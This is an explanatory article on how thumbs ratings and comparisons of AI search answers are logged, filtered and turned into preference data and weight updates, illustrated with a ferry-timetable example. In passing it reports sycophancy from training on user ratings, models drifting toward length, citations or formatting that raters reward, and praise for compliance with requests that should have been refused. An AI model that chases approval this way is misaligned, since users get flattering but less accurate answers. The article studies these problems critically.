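# How user ratings of AI answers become changes in a language model's weights

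## What a rating is and what a weight update is

AI search products answer questions in prose, usually with links to web sources, and many ask users to rate the answers. The company behind the product can use those ratings to train the language model that wrote the answers. A language model is a program whose output depends on billions of stored numbers, called weights (or parameters), and training means changing those numbers. There are several steps between a click on a thumb icon and a changed weight, and the rating can be discarded at most of them.

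A user might ask such a product, "Does the island ferry run on Sundays in winter?" Answer A is yes, with a link to an outdated timetable, and answer B is no, with a link to the current one. If the product shows only A, the user may press thumbs-down after learning that it is wrong. This is a thumbs rating, one user's verdict on one answer. A comparison is a user's choice between answers shown side by side, such as picking B over A.

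Either way, the company gets very little information. A thumbs-down on A doesn't record the reason, which could be the old timetable, the tone, or a slow page load. It also doesn't show what a better answer would have been. The comparison does supply a better answer, but not the reason it was preferred. The user may also be wrong. Somebody who badly wanted to travel on Sunday might well press thumbs-down on B, even though B is true.

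Even when people do give reasons, developers may not train on them. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an early OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing the web. Raters could add notes to each comparison, but OpenAI trained the system only on their final verdict of better, worse or equally good. To make judging easier, OpenAI required the system to cite its sources, so that raters could check a claim against a page instead of researching it from scratch. The ferry user can do the same by opening the link and looking at the date.

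### How a model writes the ferry answer

A language model writes one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could continue with "right", "around" or "back". The software picks one token, with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because of this randomness, the same question can get different answers.

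Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 as the first word of the ferry answer and "No" a probability of 0.4. About six in ten users who ask will get a yes. The probability of a longer stretch of text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If "No" has a probability of 0.4 and the next three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, that four-token opening has a probability of about 0.27. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over whole answers, and training on ratings is meant to shift probability from answers like A to answers like B.

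In a search product, "the text so far" includes the question and passages from web pages the system has retrieved. In WebGPT, for example, the model issued text commands to search Bing, follow a link, scroll, or quote a passage. The system saved each quoted passage with its page title and domain. When browsing ended, the model received the question and the saved quotations, and used them to write its answer.

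The facts in a search answer can therefore come from the weights or from the retrieved pages. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of people's preferences among answers from models with web search, found that quality on search-type questions fell significantly when a model relied only on what it had learned in training.

This limits what a rating can fix. Answer A is wrong because an old timetable got into the input and, given that page, "Yes" was the more likely word. Training can't remove the timetable from the web, but it can change how readily the model relies on an undated page or, if the model writes its own search queries, what it searches for. A thumbs-down on A does not distinguish between these two behaviors. Both affected scores in WebGPT, where writing the answer explained slightly more of the variation than browsing did, although browsing took many more steps.

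### Loss, gradient and one step of training

To change weights in a useful direction, training needs a number for how badly the model is doing. That number is the loss. For next-token prediction it is the negative logarithm of the probability p that the model gave to the correct token:

loss = −ln p

The loss is 0 when the model gives the correct token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

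The gradient is a list with one entry for every weight. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly and the others stayed put. Gradient descent then moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient entry

The learning rate is a small number that engineers choose, and it sets the size of the step.

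A toy model with a single weight w shows the whole procedure. It has only two possible tokens, "Yes" and "No", and the probability of "No" is p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). With w = −0.405, p is 0.4, as in the ferry example. If the correct token in a training example is "No", the loss is −ln 0.4, or 0.916. The gradient is p − 1, or −0.6, and the minus sign means that raising w will lower the loss. With a learning rate of 0.5, w goes up by 0.3 to −0.105, p rises to 0.474, and the loss falls to 0.747. A second step on the same example raises p to 0.539, and a third raises it to 0.596. The gains shrink because the gradient moves closer to zero as p rises.

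Training a real model repeats this for all the weights at once, with far smaller steps. The largest version of GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind much of the early work on human feedback, has 175 billion weights, so its gradient has 175 billion entries. An algorithm called backpropagation makes the calculation practical. Engineers also average the gradient over a batch of many examples before they take a step, so the ferry question contributes only a small part of that step. No weight is used only for ferries. The weights that change for this example also affect answers about trains and tax returns, so those answers shift a little too.

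This arithmetic can't use a thumbs-down directly. In the toy example, somebody had already decided that "No" was correct. A rating has to be converted into a loss, or into a score used to compute a loss, before it can change any weights.

### The order of training

Developers train a language model in stages and don't use ratings until late in the process. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns from enormous quantities of text. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the line "Mary had a little lamb" as an example. The model receives "Mary" and produces probabilities for the next word. The training software compares them with the actual next word, "had", and adjusts the weights to make "had" more likely. It then does the same with "Mary had", and continues through the line. Nobody has to label the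 text, because it already contains the correct next word.

This stage produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, a textbook on training with human feedback, shows the difference with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to list governors, senators and unrelated calendar entries. Tülu 3, which had been through the later stages, gives the name and the dates of the two terms, then stops.

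The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on good answers to sample questions with the same next-token loss. People write these answers, or developers take them from an existing model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this stage in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). In the ferry case, somebody would write a correct answer citing the current timetable, and each of its tokens would serve as the "correct token" of the toy example. Supervised fine-tuning can't use a thumbs-down alone because it needs an answer to copy.

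Preference training comes next, using answers the model writes itself. Each judgement applies to a whole answer and can be negative. According to the RLHF Book, supervised fine-tuning trains the model towards one specific response, while preference training also includes responses to avoid. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers now add another kind of reinforcement learning for tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics.

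Researchers disagree about how much these later stages can add. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that they used less than 2% of the compute and data of pre-training for the company's 2022 models, and OpenAI described the effect as unlocking abilities that the model already had. Some researchers went further and argued that a model gets nearly all its knowledge in pre-training, and that later training mostly selects a format. Lambert thinks this is wrong, and points out that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raises scores on a range of reasoning tests. The later stages have also grown. By Lambert's figures, they took about 5% of the compute for DeepSeek's R1, and the share is rising. The disagreement matters less for search, because a model can look up facts such as a ferry timetable and doesn't need preference training to put them into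 its weights. Checking the date on a page is a habit, and both sides agree that preference training can change habits.

### Early history

Researchers first tried learning from human feedback on simulated robots and Atari games, and OpenAI applied it to language models between 2020 and 2022. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues asked hired labelers to pick the better of two summaries, trained a reward model (a separate model that predicts such choices), and used its scores to train the model that wrote the summaries. According to OpenAI's own account, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way beat one with 12 billion trained only on written examples. However, the labelers tended to like longer summaries, and the models drifted to the maximum length. In 2021 Nakano and colleagues collected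 about 21,500 comparisons of search answers with references. Their best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest, and people preferred it to an answer by a human demonstrator 56% of the time. That system used the comparisons to train only the reward model, so they did not change the weights of the model that wrote the answers. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning, using a reward model. Labelers preferred the output of a version with 1.3 billion weights to that of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Most of the prompts came from users, but the ratings came from a team of about 40 contractors. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, for correctness, safety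 and other qualities. An April 2025 update, which OpenAI withdrew within days, added thumbs ratings from ChatGPT users to those signals.

### From the click to new weights

Clicking a rating does not immediately change the model's weights. *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*, an article from MIT EECS, describes the weights of a deployed model as static. If the ferry user writes back that the timetable is out of date, the next reply may well be better, but only because the complaint is now part of the input, and the effect ends with the conversation. The same article reports on an experimental method, SEAL, in which a model writes its own study notes and then uses them to update its weights. SEAL raised accuracy on question answering by nearly 15%, but performance on earlier tasks slowly declined as the updates accumulated.

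In ordinary products, companies reserve the right to train on ratings but don't promise to. If they do, the weights change later, in batches. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, when a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the entire conversation "may be used" for training, even if the user has opted out of training in general. OpenAI excludes business accounts by default. Anthropic's *Is my data used for training* has a similar rule. The company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and unlinks it from the user's identity before use.

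The delay between a rating and a weight update varies widely. OpenAI released five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a loop at the coding company Cursor that can turn users' behaviour into new weights in about five hours. The system collects billions of tokens of use for each cycle because the signal is noisy and shows progress only in large batches, so no single user's reaction changes the model on its own.

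For the ferry rating, the full route runs as follows.

1. The product logs the rating with the question, the answer or answers and, ideally, the retrieved pages. Without the pages nobody can later work out that A rested on an old timetable.
2. Engineers filter the log. For their prompts, Ouyang and colleagues removed near-duplicates, took at most 200 from any one user and filtered out personal details.
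3. They label what is left, so that it becomes training examples: answer A marked as bad, or a pair with B chosen and A rejected.
4. They turn the labels into a score or a loss. One way is to train a reward model that can score answers no user has rated. Another is to compute a loss from the rated answers directly.
5. The training software computes the gradient over a large batch, moves all the weights slightly, and repeats this many times.
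6. The company tests the result. OpenAI lists automated evaluations, safety checks and hands-on trials by its own experts, and then an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small group of users and compares the outcomes. Thumbs ratings are among those outcomes, so they can help decide which model ships even if nobody ever trained on them.
7. If the tests go well, the company releases the new weights. The next person to ask about the ferry gets the changed model, along with whatever timetable the search turns up that day.

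## Collecting ratings of search answers

Developers of a search product can learn what users thought of an answer by asking them to rate it with a thumbs up or down, asking them to compare it with another answer, or recording what they do next. Each method leaves different information out of the log, and most users never rate anything.

### Thumbs, comparisons and behaviour

A thumbs rating is an absolute judgement. Each user judges the answer by their own standard of what is good enough, and that standard varies between people and between questions. This makes it hard to compare models by their thumbs ratings. Suppose users approve of 95% of answers about ordinary ferry timetables and 70% of answers about storm cancellations, whichever model writes them. In September, 80% of questions are about timetables, and the old model gets 90% approval. By January, the new model has replaced it, only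 40% of questions are about timetables, and approval is down to 80%. The new model is no worse than the old one. Approval fell because more users asked about cancellations and got bad news.

A comparison avoids this problem because the same user judges both answers to the same question at the same time. But it doesn't show whether the preferred answer is good. If both answers relied on the old timetable, the user would still pick one, perhaps for its clearer layout, and the log would record a wrong answer as the winner. The log also doesn't show how strong the preference was, since a slight preference and a strong one produce the same click. Comparisons also take more effort, because users have to read two answers when they wanted only one.

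Every user produces behaviour without extra effort, but it is only indirect evidence of what they thought of an answer. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, studied it for AI overviews, the generated summaries that a search engine places above its ordinary results. In ordinary search, more than 30 seconds on a page suggests that the user found something worth reading. Below an AI overview, the same 30 seconds may mean that the overview didn't answer the question and the user had to look elsewhere, or that it did answer the question and made the user curious about something related. If the ferry user opens the timetable and stays for a minute, they could be checking the answer, copying down the return times or waiting for a slow PDF to load.

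A quick second search with similar words usually counts as a sign of failure, but after an AI answer, the user could be sensibly checking something that sounded right. Leaving without a click is even harder to interpret, because the user may have found the answer, given up, or believed a wrong answer and started acting on it.

Wang and colleagues had a language model interpret each user action in context. The model reads the query, the overview and the text of any result the user viewed or clicked. It marks each action as positive, negative or neutral, then predicts the user's satisfaction on a five-point scale. On two datasets, this worked better than the methods they compared it with. The larger dataset covers 6,589 queries from about 5,400 users of a commercial search engine. To train and test the model, they still had to collect explicit ratings. They used a pop-up under the overview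 to ask users for a score and, if they were satisfied or dissatisfied, a reason. Behavioural data can therefore supplement explicit ratings but not replace them. It also can't reveal an error the user hasn't noticed, because users who believe a wrong answer behave just like users who believe a correct one.

### Who rates, and when

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot received a "love" reaction, a heart that users could add by pressing and holding the message. This low rate limits what even a large experiment can detect. In their A/B test, Han and colleagues gave each version of the model at least a million prompts, and a million prompts would yield about a thousand hearts. With that many hearts per version, the counts for two identical models would often differ by several percent by chance,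 and a difference of 9% would be only just large enough to take seriously.

The people who react are also not a random sample of users, and they don't react at random moments. The hearts clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a conversation warmly. Users tended not to react positively to a refusal, even when refusing was right. In search, an honest "I could not find this winter's timetable" might well get few positive reactions too. Factual answers did get some hearts when users took them to be correct, so Answer A could get one on Friday and still leave its reader stranded on Sunday.

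The interface also affects who rates. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, examined 40 products with AI features in a project with the online marketplace eBay. Eight had no way to give feedback on those features. The others almost always asked for negative feedback, but asked for positive feedback much less often or in less detail. Some hid the controls until the user hovered over the answer or, on a phone, pressed and held it. The researchers then gave 13 eBay users a prototype and a problem to report. Some of those with a serious problem, such as a harmful answer, skipped the thumbs buttons and looked for a "report" link or customer support. Thumbs ratings may therefore miss some of the worst answers.

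Meta cared about reactions partly because they might predict whether people keep using the product. Han and colleagues used logistic regression, a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, to test which reactions correlated with users still being active 8 to 14 days after their first day. They controlled for other differences, such as how many prompts each user sent on the first day. Love reactions had the strongest positive correlation with returning, thumbs-up had a weaker positive correlation, and thumbs-down had a negative one.

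These correlations don't show that reactions cause anybody to stay. People who already enjoy the chatbot may both press hearts and come back, and in that case a model that gets more hearts won't make them stay longer. In search, a return visit is also ambiguous, since the ferry user may come back because the first answer was wrong.

### Why reactions are noisy

Meta has also tried to use reactions in a more social product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team tried to predict five things a user might do after a message: continue the conversation within ten minutes, add a heart, press thumbs-up, press thumbs-down, or write a comment. The data stayed noisy despite extensive filtering. The team kept only continued conversation and thumbs-up, which helped choose answers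 for the model to imitate, and relied mainly on the preferences of trained annotators. Four sources of noise are easy to see in a search product.

The first is delay. The ferry user learns at the pier, two days after reading answer A, that it was wrong. By then the product may have stored the conversation as one without complaints. If the user opens the app and presses thumbs-down on whatever answer is on the screen, the product records the complaint against the wrong answer. A cut-off such as Meta's ten minutes creates a similar problem, because it counts a user who reads an answer, has lunch and then continues as someone who stopped.

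People also tend to rate answers as they leave. Suppose a user asks about the Sunday ferry, then the fare, then parking, and finally says thanks. The model replies "Enjoy the island!" and gets a thumbs-up. The user probably meant to rate the whole conversation, but the log attaches the rating only to the farewell. A model trained on this log will learn that users rate farewells highly, while the helpful answers before it get no credit.

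The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down differs between kinds of question. Recipe ideas might get nine thumbs-up for every thumbs-down, while answers about cancelled ferries get equal numbers of each. If engineers pool the ratings, training can favour ferry answers that resemble recipes, with a cheerful opening and a list of things to do on the island. Comparing each rating with the usual ratings for the same kind of question reduces this effect, but only if someone has sorted the questions by kind.

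Finally, a rating can reflect feelings from earlier turns. A user who objected to the model's first answer may still be irritated when it gives a correct second answer, and may press thumbs-down on that one. Nie and colleagues dealt with a related problem when annotators compared two models over a whole conversation. After each turn, the researchers randomly chose one of the two responses to add to the conversation, regardless of which one the annotator had preferred, so that the history would not favour either model.

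### When a liked answer is not a useful one

Even when a rating is given promptly and recorded for the correct response, it measures what the user thought of the answer, which can differ from how much the answer helped. Citations are the clearest example in search. Search Arena found that people preferred answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims. This undercuts Nakano and colleagues' reason for requiring citations, which was to make claims easy to check. A user who notices the links without opening them has not checked the claims, and may reward answer A for adding three more links to the ferry company's home page.

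Other visible features are also linked to ratings. Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used a public dataset called PRISM, in which 1,396 people reported how much seven qualities of an AI response mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. Among responses to the same prompt, length, formatting and the language of refusal, which the survey had not asked about, were at least as closely tied to the ratings as the seven qualities. This doesn't prove that people care more about layout than about accuracy, because Chen and Zheng had to estimate the seven qualities from the text of the responses, and a roughly estimated quality will look less important than it is. But the ratings still contain a lot of information about layout, and training will use it along with everything else in the ratings.

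People may rely on such features because they can't tell whether the answer is right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments with helpful and unhelpful assistants. Participants adjusted their trust to an assistant's reliability only when the researchers showed them the true answers. Those who saw no true answers disagreed with the unhelpful assistant more often at the start, but kept relying on it to the same degree in later rounds. This happened even on topics where they had been confident and correct beforehand. Most search users are in a weaker position because they don't already know the answer.

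Outside factual questions too, the answers people like may not be the ones that benefit them. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) tested AI help for people writing about gratitude. Some participants received tips they could like, and those who liked a larger share of them tended to rate the experience higher (rank correlation 0.33, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The share of likes had no significant relationship with well-being or with how far participants felt in control. A small study can miss a weak relationship, and writing about gratitude is very different from looking up a ferry timetable. Still, a team that had collected only the likes would have learned very little about whether the exercise achieved its purpose.

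The obvious remedy is to measure the benefit separately. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) did this for writing by scoring drafts before and after people received feedback from one of four assistants, which ranged from strongly flattering to objective. Average gains were between 0.24 and 0.34 points on a five-point scale, and final quality did not differ significantly between assistants after adjusting for the task and the quality of the first draft. If people had strongly preferred one assistant, that preference would have been a poor guide to which one helped them write better text. A search team could run a similar test by giving people questions with known answers and checking whether they end up with the right ferry time, however they rate the answer. The reactions themselves can't provide this check, since a reward model that Meta trained on love reactions was poor at telling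 factual answers from false ones.

### Designing the rating form

Good design can make users' ratings easier to interpret, though it can't give users knowledge they lack. The eBay project is the most detailed guide to designing feedback forms. Besides the 13 users, Frik and colleagues asked 24 eBay staff, including designers, engineers and lawyers, to assess existing feedback forms.

Thumbs are a familiar signal and did better than the alternatives. One person found five stars "too many shades of gray", and some weren't sure how a flag beside the thumbs differed from a thumbs-down. Everybody noticed thumbs placed below the answer, but some took them for a simple vote and didn't expect them to open a form for details.

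It was much less clear what the thumbs referred to. When a feature produced both text and recommended products, people disagreed about whether they were rating the text, the products or the whole feature. A search answer with links has the same ambiguity. Separate thumbs for the text and for each source would help show whether a timetable was wrong or the answer had misread it. Frik and colleagues suggest separate, labelled controls for complex answers, but the eBay staff worried that these would confuse people and take more effort. There is some evidence that separate ratings are worth the effort. The researchers cite a 2023 experiment by Xu and colleagues in which feedback on particular parts of a system was more useful for training than feedback on the overall output.

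The wording of the request affects what people judge. Frik and colleagues advise against labelling the thumbs "helpful" and "not helpful", because this could draw attention to looks or usefulness and away from other problems. "Is this correct?" would be more direct, but the ferry user can't answer it before Sunday. They can answer "Does the linked page support this answer?" now, but they have to open the link to do so.

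The easiest way to find out why somebody pressed thumbs-down is to offer a menu of reasons. Frik and colleagues recommend six to eight short options, with "Other" at the end, and letting users pick several. The label has to make clear that users can pick more than one, since most participants assumed they couldn't or weren't sure. The options also need everyday words. The eBay staff had trouble telling "irrelevant" from "inaccurate", and users found "Not what I was looking for" vague and no more informative than the thumb. Users were more interested in specific complaints such as "Left out important info". For a search product, useful options might be "out of date", "the source doesn't support this" and "didn't answer my question". The first two would point to different faults in answer A.

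Free text lets users mention what the menu leaves out. It may also be a better guide to what people want than a survey of their general priorities. Chen and Zheng found that participants who had asked in writing for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, while those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Few people will write anything, though, and a compulsory box may make some leave before they have submitted even a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Frik and colleagues therefore recommend making everything after the thumb optional, because a thumb alone is better than nothing. One participant disagreed, saying that the word "optional" excuses people from answering.

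These tests had only 13 participants, all eBay users aged 36 to 70, who reacted to problems that the researchers had asked them to imagine. The results are good evidence about which forms people understand, but the project did not test whether those forms also yield ratings that train a better model.

When users compare two answers, the order in which they appear can bias the result. If the product always shows the new model's answer on the left, any habit of picking the left one will look like a preference for the new model. Suppose one user in ten picks the left answer without reading, and the others split evenly. The left answer then wins 55% of the time, even though it is no better. Showing the answers in random order cancels out this bias on average, but the careless clicks remain in the data as noise. Nie and colleagues also randomized the position of the better response when they trained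 a model to judge pairs of responses.

A "both bad" button covers the case where both answers rely on the old timetable. Without it, the user has to choose a winner or skip the question, and a forced choice can teach the model to imitate a wrong answer. Paid annotators can also write a better answer. The annotators at Meta did this when both responses broke a character's instructions, which gave the model a good example to learn from. A search user won't do that for free, but might press "both bad" and then "out of date".

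The timing of the request is harder to settle. Asking right after the answer reaches the most people and attaches the rating to the right text, but the ferry user doesn't yet know whether the answer was correct. Frik and colleagues found it least confusing to accept one rating per answer and then disable the thumbs, with 5 to 10 seconds to undo the rating. A user who pressed thumbs-up on Friday then couldn't change it after finding that the ferry wasn't running. They suggest testing an option to edit ratings, and the case for it is stronger in search than in most products. The company could also ask on Monday whether the ferry ran. The replies would be based on the outcome instead of a first impression, but fewer people would reply, and those who had missed a trip because of a wrong answer would probably be the most eager to.

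## Turning logged ratings into training examples

Before a rating can train a model, somebody has to match it to the answer the user rated, check that the company is allowed to use it, work out what went wrong and, in most cases, find a better answer.

### What to store with a rating

Suppose the log contains only the ferry question and a thumbs-down. Because the model says yes about six times in ten and no the other four, engineers can't tell which answer the user disliked, and asking the model again won't settle it. A usable record needs at least these items:

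| What to store | Ferry example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The question and earlier turns | "Does the island ferry run on Sundays in winter?" | Nobody can judge whether the answer fitted the request |
| The retrieved pages, as the model received them | Last winter's timetable, with its address, date and text | The ferry company may since have changed the page, so the error looks like an invention |
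| The exact answer and its links | Answer A, word for word | The thumbs-down could refer to a yes or a no |
| The model version and its instructions | The October release, told to answer briefly | Complaints about a retired model look like faults in the current one |
| The sampling settings | How much randomness the software allowed in choosing words | A rare slip looks the same as the model's usual answer |
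| The position on the screen | Alone, above the ordinary results | In a comparison, a habit of picking the left answer looks like a preference |

The record of a rated answer can easily lack pages that the model read. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the record stored with a thumbs rating leaves out the raw content of connectors, which link the model to outside sources such as Google Drive. If the ferry timetable had come through a connector, a reviewer would see the wrong answer but not the timetable, unless somebody had copied its text into the chat.

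The model version matters because logs go out of date. Nie and colleagues trained the same starting model twice, once on users' conversations with the latest model and once on conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the model trained on recent conversations increased use among active users by 10.6% relative to the other, and increased how regularly people used the product by 1.6%. Their product is for entertainment, so the size of the gain may not carry over to search, but the reason for it probably does. For example, if the current model already checks the dates on timetables, training it on a thousand old complaints about outdated ones would target a mistake it no longer makes.

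### Which conversations a company may use

Under OpenAI's terms, a thumbs rating can override a user's general choice about training. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in October 2026, users can turn off the setting that saves their activity, but if they then send feedback, Google also collects the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploaded files and data from connected apps. Trained reviewers read this material, and Google keeps the reviewed data for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. Anthropic does not combine feedback with the user's other conversations.

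OpenAI and Anthropic have stricter rules for business data, which both exclude from training by default. But if an employee rates an answer thumbs up or down, Anthropic may train on that chat. Owners of its Team and Enterprise plans can turn off the rating buttons to prevent this.

So a user who wants to complain about a timetable may share much more. If the ferry user mentioned a hospital appointment on the island earlier in the chat, the company receives that detail with the thumbs-down. The record should therefore include the terms that applied when the user clicked, so that before anybody reads a conversation, software can exclude it if the company has no right to use it.

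### Filtering and sampling

The next step is to remove private and unsafe material. Nie and colleagues ran rule-based and model-based checks for personally identifying details before giving any conversation to annotators or using it for training. Anthropic says it uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data.

Positive ratings also need a safety check. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied feedback that users typed during chatbot conversations, using two public datasets, WildChat and LMSYS. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. The researchers read examples and found users praising the model for complying with requests it should have refused. A pipeline that treated all praise as a sign of quality would train the model to comply with such requests.

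If thousands of people ask about the same ferry after a storm, their ratings could crowd out everything else. Nie and colleagues converted each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and removed conversations that were too close to others. In search, this needs care because almost identical questions may have opposite answers, such as whether a ferry runs on Sundays in winter or in summer. Engineers should also count the ratings before removing duplicates, since forty complaints about one answer are stronger evidence than a single complaint.

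Meta then balanced the sample by language, region, purpose, length and difficulty. At least 10% of it had to come from the first turn of a conversation, because first impressions matter, and no single AI character could supply more than 3% of conversations, however popular it was. A search company could set similar limits for each website or type of question, so that the model doesn't learn mostly from one group of users, such as ferry passengers.

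To find difficult questions, the team generated several answers to each question and picked the questions on which the reward model's scores varied widely. Picking questions whose answers scored low had produced four times too many role-play and romance conversations, and the reward model also gave longer conversations lower scores regardless of quality. The ferry question would qualify if the reward model scored the right answer much higher than the wrong one, because the language model sometimes answers yes and sometimes no.

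### Finding out what failed

A thumbs-down on a search answer may have nothing to do with how the model wrote it. Before making a training example, a reviewer should open the stored pages and find the step that failed:

- If a current timetable exists but the search system returned only last winter's, retrieval failed. Engineers can change how the system ranks pages or, if the model writes its own search queries, train it to write better ones.
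- If the ferry company never updated its website, the source failed. Training can still teach the model to mention the page's date.
- If the product's instructions told the model to answer in one short sentence without caveats, engineers can rewrite the instructions without changing any weights.
- If the model had both timetables and used the old one, the writing failed, and the case is a good candidate for preference training.

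Answer A belongs to the first group, since "Yes" was a fair reading of the outdated page. An annotator who knows the truth might pair A with a plain "No". But if the old timetable is still the only page in the input, that pair would train the model to contradict its source by guessing. A better answer from the same page would be that last winter's timetable showed Sunday sailings and that the user should check this year's.

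The fault can also lie in the training system. Nie and colleagues found that their model often replied in English to messages in Hindi, and that their reward model was biased towards those English replies. They collected new examples for the model that writes the replies. They also collected extra comparisons to correct the reward model, because otherwise they would still have been training the writing model against a biased score. On a difficult test set, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%.

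### From a thumbs-down to a preference pair

A thumbs-down supplies only the rejected half of a preference pair. Some training methods can use it alone, but most need a chosen answer as well. In the ferry case, a useful pair would be:

- **Input:** the question, last winter's timetable and this winter's timetable.
- **Chosen:** "No, there are no Sunday sailings this winter", with a link to the current timetable.
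- **Rejected:** answer A, with its link to the old one.

The input includes both timetables so that the model learns to use the newer one. With only the current timetable, the model would probably have answered correctly, so the training pair would have taught it little.

Sometimes the log already contains the chosen answer, because the model corrected itself after a complaint and the user was then satisfied. Using that answer assumes the user was right to be satisfied. Such cases are rare. In WildFeedback, a dataset made from WildChat by labelling signs of satisfaction, 491 of 88,920 conversations went from dissatisfied to satisfied in this way.

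A company can also pay people to supply the chosen answer, as Nie and colleagues did by having annotators rank or rewrite replies. Google has its reviewers suggest better responses too. Annotators must be able to recognise a better answer, so for search they need the pages and enough time to read them. Meta also discarded pairs whose replies differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the model would not learn to get better ratings through those features.

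Another option is to have a model rewrite the answer using the user's complaint. In *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) first turn the complaint into rules. If a user complains that a news report about a scientific paper is too technical, the rules might be to use plain language and emphasise the paper's effect on society. The model revises its answer to follow the rules, and the revision becomes the chosen answer. This works only if the complaint is right and the model can act on it.

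The researchers point out that the complaint is hard to check. If it differs sharply from what the model would have predicted, it may contain information missing from the model, or it may be wrong, and the model can't reliably distinguish the two. Their system therefore has the model predict the rules without the complaint in its input. When the prediction is close, the system trains on the revised answers. When it is far off, the system instead trains a separate critic that suggests changes to draft answers, which limits the damage from bad feedback. A complaint that the ferry stopped running on Sundays this year could easily count as far off, even though the model needs to learn this. A search product has an advantage here because it can check the complaint by looking for the current timetable.

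The easiest option is to ask the current model again and assume that its new answer is better than the one the user disliked. In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used the disliked answer from the log as the rejected example and a new answer from the model in training as the chosen one. They showed the model the user's complaint and asked it to improve, although leaving this step out made little difference. They repeated the process with each new version of the model. After two rounds, a model with 7 billion weights went from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench, a test built from difficult questions by real users. Doing the reverse, with answers that users had liked as chosen and new answers as rejected, lowered the score to 37.9.

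Those results may depend on which models wrote the answers. ChatGPT had written the logged answers, while the researchers were training Alibaba's newer Qwen models. The fresh answers may often have been better because a newer model wrote them. They would have less of this advantage at a company using recent logs from its own model.

Fresh answers also don't help much if the cause of the mistake is still there. If the input still contains only the old timetable, about 60 of 100 fresh ferry answers will again be yes. Those 60 pairs compare one wrong answer with another, so they teach the model only about differences in wording. The other 40 push it towards answering no when no page in the input supports that answer. Fixing retrieval first would avoid both problems.

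### How far annotators need to agree

When annotators disagree about which answer is better, a company could keep only the pairs on which they all agree. Nie and colleagues tested whether this is worthwhile. Three people independently judged each pair of replies, and the researchers trained reward models on three versions of the results. They measured how often each model picked the same reply as a single annotator, and how often it picked the annotators' choice on pairs where all three agreed.

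| Labels used for training | Accuracy against one random annotator | Accuracy where all three agreed |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Only unanimous pairs | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All labels, including conflicting ones | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Training on one random label per pair worked as well as training on unanimous pairs, with only a third of the judgements. The improvement was clear only on test pairs with unanimous labels, as one would expect if the other test labels were noisy. If 30% of the test labels are wrong at random, a reward model whose true accuracy rises by ten points will appear to improve by only four. A company with a limited budget could therefore collect single labels for training and save repeated labels for testing.

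These annotators were judging how engaging a reply was, which is a matter of taste. Nie and colleagues warn that factual tasks may need stricter agreement. Agreement isn't enough for the ferry question, because three annotators who don't open the timetable can all pick the same wrong answer, and one annotator who checks the date would be more useful.

### Whether written complaints help

A written complaint such as "that timetable is from last year" contains much more information than a thumbs-down, but researchers disagree about whether it makes better training data.

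Liu and colleagues found that using users' complaints to write new answers often didn't produce better training data. They used a language model to find complaints in two collections of conversations, then had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, write new answers. They gave it the complaint for one set of answers and only the original question for the other. They then trained two older models with about 7 billion weights on each set. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short conversations written by people, training on the answers that used complaints gave better results in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, it gave worse results in all four. With the WildChat data, for example, one of the models, Mistral, scored 31.8 with complaints and 51.7 without.

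One possible reason is that WildBench questions usually state clearly what the user wants. A model trained on complaints may learn to guess at unstated wishes and follow instructions less closely. Complaints were also hard to find, and the researchers' automatic method found only about 36% of the feedback in conversations they had labelled by hand.

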